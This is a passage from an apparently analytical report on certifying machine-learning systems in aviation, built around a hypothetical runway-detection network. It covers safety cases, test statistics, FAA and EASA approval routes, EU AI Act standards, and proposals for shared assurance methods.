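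Faster procedures would still leave general-purpose models without a pass criterion. The runway team can derive a limit of 10⁻⁴ because it knows the task, the hazard and the pilot's role, but a developer who sells a model for any purpose knows none of these. The March 2026 Shonan Meeting expert seminar *LLM-Guided Synthesis, Testing, and Verification of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) acknowledged that such models bring "unprecedented capabilities" to vehicles and robots, but also pose significant challenges for testing and verification.

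For now, the case for using narrow networks in safety-critical functions is stronger. The runway team could train a small network to sort notices into "open", "closed" and "unclear", and use a language model only to suggest labels for people to check. If the small network misclassifies notices with unusual wording, the team could replace it with a language model that has frozen weights, cannot take actions and can give only the same three answers. The team could then test the model on 30,000 real notices in exactly the format used in service, so the model would have little chance of distinguishing the test from normal operation.

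## Assembling the evidence and obtaining approval

The runway team now has a description of the operating domain, a test of 30,000 approaches, a comparison on the target device and a monitor. None of these shows by itself that the system is safe enough. Christensen and colleagues cite a review of certification methods for machine learning, which concluded that formal verification, runtime monitoring and architectural constraints each address only some of the objectives. The team therefore has to explain how its evidence as a whole shows that the system is safe enough, and then convince an aviation authority.

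### A safety case for the runway system

A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the network makes a dangerous error in at most one approach in 10,000". The evidence might be a test report. The argument is the reasoning for why that evidence is enough, and it usually depends on assumptions, for instance that the test approaches resemble real ones. A challenge is a specific reason the claim could be false despite the evidence.

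The top claim for the runway system is that, within its operating domain, it shows a dangerously wrong position without a warning in at most one approach in 100,000. The argument multiplies the network's error limit of 10⁻⁴ by the monitor's miss rate of one in ten. It needs five supporting claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| An undetected wrong position is a major failure, not a hazardous one | Simulator trials in which pilots notice and correct it | Pilots use the system only when they can see the runway | Pilots may start to rely on it in haze |
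| The operating domain includes every condition that matters | The list of ranges, reviewed by pilots | The pilot or the system notices when a condition is outside the domain | A new taxiway may look like a runway |
| The network makes a dangerous error in at most one approach in 10,000 | 30,000 random approaches without one | Later approaches resemble the tested ones | A new operator may land on wet runways more often |
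| The deployed model's positions differ from the tested model's by at most half a metre | Recordings replayed on the target device | The recordings include the worst differences | The runway and a taxiway may get almost equal scores |
| The monitor misses at most one dangerous error in ten | 29 network errors, all caught | These errors resemble those in service | Fog may affect the network and the monitor together |

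Combining the two claims lowers the confidence that both are true. The tests of the network and the monitor each have a 5% chance of passing a part that is just outside its limit, so the chance that at least one result is wrong can be almost 10%. To keep the total at 5%, the team could allow 2.5% for each test, but it would then need about 36,900 approaches and 36 network errors.

The claim about the monitor is the weakest part of the argument. If the network passes its test without a dangerous error, the team has no errors from that test on which to try the monitor. The 29 errors therefore have to come from elsewhere, most likely a simulator, and the team has to assume that the simulator produces the right kinds of error in the right proportions.

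The team can remove this link by testing the network and monitor together on 300,000 approaches. Ten test aircraft would need about four years, but 50 customers' aircraft making a combined 1,000 approaches a day could complete them in 300 days. The aircraft would record the system's output with the display switched off, so that errors could do no harm.

Aviation authorities normally ask applicants to show compliance with each regulation and do not require a safety case in this form. Preparing one is still worthwhile because a weak link like this is hard to find in separate test reports.

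### UL 4600 and confirmation bias

Underwriters Laboratories, a US safety organisation, published the first edition of UL 4600 in April 2020. The standard covers autonomous products, mainly self-driving vehicles, and its central requirement is a safety case. Much of the text lists topics that the developer must address, and an independent assessor checks the result. The developer must also define indicators that can show in service that a claim no longer holds. For the runway system, one indicator could be the share of landings on wet runways.

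UL 4600 doesn't set numerical pass marks, so a developer would have to justify a limit like 10⁻⁵ some other way. It is also meant for products that operate without human supervision, so the runway team could use its lists but could not apply the whole standard as written. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the aviation working group considered both UL 4600 and AMLAS when it drafted ED-324/ARP6983.

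Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People who have to argue that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and may overlook evidence against it. Critics often cite the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that those who prepared its safety case had already assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and that they missed a serious fire hazard.

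Defenders of safety cases reply that confirmation bias affects anyone who judges their own work, including a developer who checks off the objectives of a standard, and that a written argument at least gives outsiders specific claims to challenge. Some also have reviewers write down reasons why each claim could be false, called defeaters. The developer must then refute each defeater or record it as a remaining doubt.

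A formal analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network, in slides by Cofer (2023), shows why such questions matter. The verifier Marabou confirmed that the aircraft always turned away from another aircraft flying in the same direction if it was closer than 2,750 metres. But the analysis found that it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. A team seeking only favourable results could have stopped after the first one and put a valid proof in its safety case without discovering this failure.

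The reply is convincing only if the challengers have time, access to the data and no stake in the outcome. A team that writes its own challenges tends to choose ones it can answer, and the runway team's table has the same weakness.

### The Collins cruise-altitude network

Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function is the best-documented case of a regulator agreeing on how to approve a neural network. The function uses a compact network in place of a heavier algorithm to recommend cruising altitudes. It is at Level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice.

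Collins chose the function because it was modest. In a panel discussion reported in *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), Kyle Ford of Collins said that the function added no new capability and that the company wanted to test the certification path itself. Collins worked with the FAA for more than a year. The network's weights stay frozen after training, so the same input always gives the same output.

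Collins began by submitting a white paper to the FAA. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, describe three kinds of information in it:

- the network's design, its intended use and its operating domain;
- the training data, how Collins collected and curated them, and the training procedure, with its tools and settings;
- test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability and the criteria for the advisory function.

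The FAA and Collins then agreed on a means of compliance, an accepted way of showing that a design meets the regulations. They recorded it in SP06883WI-Q, an issue paper, which is a document the FAA uses to settle how existing rules apply to something new. It applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for types of equipment. The network was only one part of a larger program, but this did not reduce the rigour required of Collins.

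Bezzecchi and colleagues do not list the conventional objectives that the issue paper changed. It may have changed few, since Dmitriev and colleagues had already argued that a frozen network can meet every applicable objective at Level D. The old algorithm could also supply the right answer for any test input. The FAA probably also needed evidence about the data and the training, which DO-178C doesn't cover.

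A Level C system would need larger changes, as *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) shows for a network that reads airport signs. The paper treats the trained network as the low-level requirements and tests it to show compliance with the high-level requirements. Traceability between the two levels of requirements remains a problem, and the analysis omits structural coverage because the figure would not be representative. Christensen and colleagues cite this work as one demonstration that machine learning is compatible with conventional assurance up to Level C. That seems generous, because an authority would still have to accept something in place of the missing coverage.

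The issue paper is an agreement about evidence. Collins would still need an FAA authorisation for the equipment that contains the network, and somebody would need approval to install that equipment in an aircraft. Neither Bezzecchi and colleagues nor Ford mentions any approved equipment, so the case shows only that the FAA will agree to a method for a simple network.

### The FAA's route and EASA's route

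The FAA wants to learn from individual applications like this one before it writes general rules. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance recommends using existing methods unless they are clearly insufficient, and applying AI to low-criticality functions before more critical ones. It suggests gaining early experience in lower-risk settings such as experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights. The first approvals are to cover only models that have stopped learning.

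EASA began with general guidance in its concept papers. It applies them to individual projects through certification review items, which resemble issue papers, and special conditions, which add requirements for designs that the existing rules don't cover. *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (EASA, 2022) is a special condition for small aeroplanes, so it could apply to the runway system. The special condition refers applicants to the first concept paper for advice and has no associated means of compliance.

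| | FAA | EASA |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A specific product | General objectives |
| Instrument for a project | Issue paper | Special condition or certification review item |
| Initial limits | Low criticality first; frozen models | No Level A or B; mainly supervised learning before deployment |
| Main emphasis | Measured properties of the finished model | The whole process, from data to deployment |
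| Main weakness | One agreement may not help the next applicant | No approved product has yet tested the guidance in public |

The Collins agreement would help the runway team only a little, because no earlier algorithm can locate the runway in an image. EASA's objectives fit a camera system better, but they don't set the pass marks.

EASA's initial exclusion of Levels A and B is easy to defend, because their failure limits are the hardest to test. But the exclusion means developers can't yet use EASA's process to find out what evidence would be enough for functions at those levels.

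A company that sells equipment in both the US and Europe may have to prepare two sets of evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the extra cost could make machine learning uneconomic. The FAA and EASA agreed in 2026 to work on harmonising their approval pathways, according to AVweb's *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (2026).

### Waiting for the first EASA approval

Daedalean, which helped EASA develop the W-shaped cycle, has tried both routes at once with a camera system that detects other aircraft. The company says it applied for approval in December 2021 and received an issue paper from the FAA and a certification review item from EASA in April 2022. It hoped for Level C approval in 2023. Its schedule also included a system to help pilots land, similar to the runway example, in 2023, and a Level B version for emergency landings in 2024.

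The expected dates for a first certification have slipped repeatedly. EASA's AI programme manager said that the framework would allow one in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). A sponsored article in AIN (2025) gave the end of that year as Daedalean's target and reported that regulators had completed two of four audits. Bezzecchi and colleagues also expected EASA's first approvals by then. But in October 2025 AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, reported that no safety-critical AI had been certified for civil aviation.

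There was still no sign of an EASA approval in September 2026. EASA's paper for the Asian and Pacific authorities lists guidance, proposed rules and research among its recent work, but no approved product. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, a report from EASA's AI conference that month, doesn't mention one either. Neither text is a register of approvals, so one could have gone unmentioned, but EASA would have had good reason to announce its first approval. Comments on EASA's first proposed rules had closed in March, and the agency had not yet published its responses.

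Vertical reported that Destinus, a European developer of flight technology, was buying Daedalean in 2025. The purchase may have affected the schedule, so the delay doesn't show that Daedalean's evidence is inadequate. Still, developers have no publicly available EASA approval from which to judge how much evidence is enough.

### Approving updates in advance

Approval normally covers one frozen network. At the panel Evans describes, Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air-taxi company Joby Aviation said that models might one day receive periodic updates without full recertification, but that regulators and industry still have to define how.

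Medical regulation is further along. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. Congress gave it explicit authority to do this in December 2022, and the FDA published final guidance for AI software in December 2024. The plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the developer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The developer can then release an update without submitting a new application, provided the update follows the plan.

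Suppose software detects a disease in scans, and its plan allows retraining on images from a new scanner. The developer must show with 95% confidence that each update finds at least 90% of cases. In a test on 500 new patients with the disease, an update would have to find at least 462. A version whose true detection rate is exactly 90% has about a 4% chance of passing. But if the developer tests ten such versions, each on new patients, the chance that at least one passes is about a third. The plan therefore has to limit the number of attempts.

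The same idea could work for the runway system, but each retrained network would need another 30,000 approaches and a new test of the monitor. The 50 aircraft could fly these approaches in a month with the new network running but not displaying its output. The plan could not let the team extend the operating domain to fog, because this would change the hazard on which the limits are based.

### What an assessor should ask

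EASA's conference paper suggests questions for early talks between authorities and applicants, from the intended function to monitoring in service. An assessor of the runway system could start with those and ask the following, in this order, because a bad answer to an early question can make the later evidence irrelevant:

1. **What is the system for, and what must nobody use it for?** The answer should name the decisions that pilots will base on it.
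2. **What is the worst thing a wrong output can do?** If the answer depends on the pilot noticing the error, the assessor should ask for trials in which pilots did.
3. **Where does the limit come from, and when did the team set it?** A dated document should show that the team chose it before testing.
4. **Which real flights does the test represent?** The assessor needs the number of independent approaches and airports, not the number of images.
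5. **How many networks did the team test?** A good result means less if the team picked it from fifty.
6. **Is the tested model the one in the aircraft?** The weights, compiler and processor should match, or the team should have measured the difference.
7. **What catches the remaining errors, and on which errors did the team test it?** Invented errors are weaker evidence than real ones.
8. **Who tried to prove the claims wrong?** If they found nothing, the assessor should ask how long they looked and what data they had.
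9. **What would make the operator restrict or withdraw the system?** The answer should include a number and the name of the person who decides.
10. **What can the assessor check directly?** With the recordings and the scoring program, an assessor can repeat part of the test instead of relying on the developer's report.

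## How common standards could form

Two assessors could ask the runway team all ten questions and still disagree about whether its evidence is good enough, because no standard defines a sufficient answer. Five explanations for the lack of a standard seem plausible, but the evidence supports some much better than others.

### Why agreement is slow

Rapid change is a poor explanation for the lack of common standards for the runway network, though it is a good one for general-purpose models, where a benchmark can go from hard to mostly solved within months. The first issue of ED-324 covers only supervised networks that stop learning before they enter service, which were already familiar when the working group started in 2019. Questions such as how finely to divide the operating domain would be the same for a network from 2016. New techniques do add work, and EUROCAE plans a separate report on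 reinforcement learning for June 2027.

Sectors also tolerate different levels of risk, but this mainly affects the pass mark. They could share the failure-free test, because it works for any risk limit and a stricter limit only requires more trials.

Companies rarely publish their training data or their failures, which may slow agreement on common standards. The two areas with the most agreement, adversarial testing and formal verification, both rely on public networks and problems. But openness isn't enough by itself, since researchers argued for years about neuron coverage even though they had public data. Secrecy probably does more harm in approvals. For example, the public account of the FAA's agreement with Collins doesn't list which conventional objectives the agreement changed.

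The evidence that research rewards new methods over replication is circumstantial. Researchers have proposed dozens of neuron coverage criteria, while Zhang and Li's review of 83 papers found little work on making tests repeatable. But several groups have published replications with unfavourable results, so journals and conferences accept such work.

The best-supported explanation is that regulators and developers are waiting for each other. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute EASA's exclusion of Levels A and B partly to limited operational experience, which is hard to gain at those levels without an approval. EASA wants ED-324 to draw on current certification projects, while applicants want the standard before they design their evidence. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* mentions a traffic detection system that EASA might certify early in 2026, but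 there was no sign of an approval by that September. Developers can gain some experience without approval, such as by recording a system's output with the display switched off.

These five causes do not include disagreement about what the evidence should show. The FAA and EASA apply similar failure limits to large aircraft, yet they have different objections to ED-324. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA thinks the draft focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. EASA mainly worries that the standard will arrive too late for its rulemaking, and it insists that the standard keep covering air traffic systems as well as aircraft. More test data would not resolve the FAA's objection, which is about how much a careful process should count when someone can measure the result.

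### EASA's proposed rules

The EU AI Act sets requirements for accuracy, robustness, data quality and other properties of high-risk AI systems. Most of these requirements don't apply directly to aircraft, but Article 108 obliges the European Commission to take them into account when it adopts aviation rules. EASA drafts the technical content of those rules.

EASA published its first draft, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA issues a notice of proposed amendment (NPA) for public comment, so the draft is not yet binding. EASA describes the draft as a set of detailed specifications that should also make it easier to extend AI to other areas of aviation later. It covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them.

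*EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned to issue a second proposal in 2026, applying this general framework to individual domains. Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb reported that the second had not yet been issued. Until EASA issues it, the runway team can read the general specifications but not how EASA intends to apply them to aircraft equipment.

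EASA's worry about timing was justified for the first proposal. The comment period ended about nine months before ED-324's current target date, so EASA had to consult the public without a finished industry standard to refer to.

### Harmonised standards and presumption of conformity

For medical devices, the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply more directly, and manufacturers can use harmonised standards to meet them. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, write these standards at the European Commission's request through a joint committee called JTC 21. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks whether each standard accurately reflects the law and, if it does, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

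From then on, a manufacturer that follows the standard benefits from a *presumption of conformity*, which means that authorities presume its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Using the standard is voluntary, but a manufacturer that chooses another method has to show that the method satisfies the law. The presumption is rebuttable, so an authority can still act against a product that turns out to be dangerous.

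The first such standard, EN 18286, is now in place. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October. The law firm Arthur Cox explains in *Horizon Scanner* (2026) that the presumption covers only Article 17 of the Act, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as a framework for governance, documentation and life-cycle control that isn't specific to any sector. Such a framework can require a company to record how many tumours its detector misses, but it doesn't set a limit on that number.

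The standards closest to that question are unfinished. In July 2026, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, still listed the standards on evaluating computer vision accuracy and on dataset quality as under development. The CEN-CENELEC committee sent its draft, *AI Risk Management* (2026), to national members for comment in May 2026.

The whole programme is well behind schedule. Slides published by the Council of the European Union show that the original deadline was April 2025 and the Commission later moved it to August 2026, the month the high-risk duties were due to start. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided that standards could skip the final vote if the preceding consultation went well, in which case comments from that consultation would wait for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development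 of Standards* (2025) calls this "an exceptional and temporary measure".

In July 2026 the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the late standards as one reason.

The new dates leave little room for further delay. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date for the standard on logging. EN 18286 took about three months from adoption to legal effect. At the same pace, the logging standard would take effect around the start of September 2027, three months before the first group of duties starts. The Commission is also drafting guidelines to use if standards are late, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*.

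The standards process has drawn complaints about transparency as well as speed. On 27 November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman asked the Commission for more openness in how these standards are made (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). A European Ombudsman document on AI standardisation shows that a complainant had asked about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on JTC 21. These questions matter because a presumption of conformity gives legal weight to a committee's choices.

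The July regulation also sets a useful precedent for sharing standards between sectors. It removed machinery from the products to which the high-risk requirements apply directly, so machinery will get its AI requirements through its own rules, as aviation does. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can follow those written for the AI Act and still benefit from the presumption. The regulation has no equivalent arrangement for aviation.

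### Proposals for convergence

A legal route gives a method official acceptance, but it can't ensure that two laboratories get the same result. The table lists six proposals and shows which parts of the definition of a reference method each would help satisfy. The costs are rough judgements based on the runway example.

| Proposal | Who could do it | Main cost | What it would help to satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
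| Common reporting of conditions and uncertainty | ISO/IEC, journals and authorities | A few days per project | Repeatability; stated conditions |
| Reference networks with known defects | A university or public research institute | Training the networks and replacing them regularly | Repeatability; agreement between laboratories |
| Blind laboratory comparisons | A measurement institute, with EASA or the FAA | Test flights and staff time | Repeatability; agreement between laboratories |
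| Pooled incident data | An independent body trusted by operators | Legal work, and protecting companies' identities | Stated conditions |
| Published worked use cases | An authority and a willing applicant | The applicant's lead over competitors | Repeatability; a justified pass criterion; official acceptance |
| Mutual FAA–EASA acceptance | The two authorities | Joint reviews and negotiation | Official acceptance |

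Common reporting would take the least work and could start at once. Suppose one developer reports no dangerous errors in 30,000 images, and another reports two in 5,000 approaches. If each approach yields 1,000 images, the first developer tested only 30 approaches, which is enough to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate per approach is below about 9.5%. Despite the two errors, the second developer's result puts the limit at about 0.13%, roughly 75 times lower. A one-page form listing the number of independent approaches, the airports, the weather and the confidence limit would make this difference clear. ISO/IEC is already drafting a standard, 4213, on performance measurement for tasks such as classification, which could include some of these fields.

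Reference networks would be used to test the test methods. An institute could train 20 faulty runway networks and 20 good ones, and ask each laboratory to sort them without telling it which are faulty. If a laboratory's method detects 18 of the 20 faulty networks, the laboratory can claim with 95% confidence that the method detects at least about 72% of faults of that kind. To claim a detection rate of at least 95% with the same confidence, it would have to detect 59 out of 59. The institute would need to keep some networks secret and replace them regularly, since developers could otherwise tune their methods to the published ones. The main weakness is that planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

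In a blind comparison, several laboratories assess the same network, and each submits its result before seeing the others'. Because the comparison tests the method, it can use a deliberately poor network, which requires far fewer flights. If the network fails in about 10% of approaches, each laboratory needs only 300 approaches, or 15 days of flying, to see about 30 failures. At an assumed €100 per approach, the flights for five laboratories would cost €150,000 in total, whereas 30,000 approaches each would be far too expensive.

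Suppose the laboratories find 27, 31, 34, 29 and 59 failures. Chance alone would produce a spread this wide less than once in 1,000 comparisons, so the fifth laboratory must have done something different. The organiser should run the comparison in two stages to find out what. In the first, all the laboratories score the same recordings, so any difference comes from the scoring. In the second, each laboratory plans its own flights from the same written description of the operating domain. If the results agree in the first stage but not in the second, the likely cause is the description or the way the laboratories chose their flights. Agreement on a poor network is only partial evidence that the laboratories would agree on a good one, because a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁴ depends much more on rare conditions that a laboratory could miss.

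Pooled incident data would help find such conditions. Suppose an unlisted kind of taxiway causes one dangerous error in 50,000 approaches. An operator flying 20,000 approaches a year has about a 6% chance of seeing the error at least twice, roughly the minimum needed to suspect a pattern. Ten such operators pooling their data have a 91% chance. They would all have to use the same definition of an error and report how many approaches they flew, because a list of incidents doesn't give a rate. A draft standard, ISO/IEC 25870, is intended to define the data elements for reporting AI incidents. Operators may still hesitate to report errors that could expose them to lawsuits, so an independent body should remove their names before sharing the data. Even then, failures of one network are weak evidence of the failure rate of another.

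Worked use cases would show developers what evidence an authority considers sufficient. Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend that authorities publish more detailed issue papers and certification review items for common uses of AI. However, the first applicant, such as Collins, pays for the negotiations, and its competitors then get the result for free. Authorities could reduce this problem by publishing a complete example for a hypothetical system, with real data and a decision on each piece of evidence, though no actual product would have depended on those decisions.

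### One approval for two authorities

Developers would avoid the most duplicated work if regulators accepted each other's findings. Bezzecchi and colleagues want the FAA and EASA to do this through the existing US–EU safety agreement. They also want the agencies to finish ED-324 and recognise it in their official guidance, as they do DO-178C, and they recommend joint pilot projects. They give no figures for the cost of duplicated certification, and all three work for manufacturers that would benefit from the change.

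A joint pilot could also narrow the dispute over ED-324. The developer could follow the ED-324 process, then describe the finished model in terms of the FAA's six characteristics. Both authorities would see the same file and could record where they disagree. If the FAA found that the process records never changed its decision, it would have evidence to support asking for fewer of them.

EASA has suggested looser cooperation to the authorities of Asia and the Pacific. It sees more value in common questions, terminology and expectations about evidence than in a single regulatory model. These are easier to agree on because each authority still makes its own decisions. But a developer could answer the same question for two authorities and get different verdicts, so this approach would remove only part of the burden.

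Mutual acceptance does not make a method better. If both authorities accepted a weak check, such as pairwise coverage of the operating domain, a developer could rely on it to sell worldwide. Comparisons between laboratories should therefore come before mutual acceptance, or at least happen at the same time.

### Would early standards entrench weak methods?

The strongest reason for waiting is that a standard can remain in use after research has undermined it. Suppose a standard written in 2018 had required 90% neuron coverage. Two years later, Harel-Canada and colleagues found that higher coverage often went with fewer detected errors. By then, companies would have bought tools and trained staff to reach 90%, and product approvals would have depended on that figure. A presumption of conformity would have made this worse, because a manufacturer that already met the standard would have had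 little legal reason to do more. Deferring reviewers' comments to the next version adds to the risk, because a committee could publish a standard with faults that reviewers had already pointed out.

Supporters of setting standards sooner can reply that a standard can specify what developers must report and what result is acceptable without prescribing a technique. For the runway system, it could require 95% confidence that dangerous errors occur in at most one approach in 10,000, together with a description of the conditions. A developer could meet this requirement with a failure-free test today and with a more efficient statistical method later. In formal verification, VNN-LIB already standardizes how problems are written while leaving the choice of verifier open.

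This reply is mostly convincing, but acceptance criteria can be badly chosen too. A limit on errors per image would let developers choose their own techniques, but a network could meet it and still make errors in dangerous runs of consecutive images. A confidence figure also depends on the technique used to calculate it. One developer could reach 95% by counting failures, and another by fitting a normal curve to 1,000 samples and extrapolating far beyond them. A standard that accepted both figures equally would encourage developers to use the second, weaker method because it takes less work.

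The standard would therefore need rules for which techniques it accepts. It could accept any technique that has passed a blind comparison and found a stated share of the planted defects in the reference networks. New techniques could then qualify without changes to the standard, and a technique could lose its acceptance if it failed on a new set of networks. This would work only for techniques whose results someone can check, so the standard still could not support a claim of 10⁻⁹.

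Waiting also has risks. Developers and authorities already agree on thresholds project by project, often in unpublished documents. A weak method can become established this way too, because an authority that has accepted it once may find it hard to refuse the next applicant. Outside researchers also have no text to criticise. A provisional standard with an expiry date would at least be public. ISO/PAS 8800 roughly follows this model for cars.
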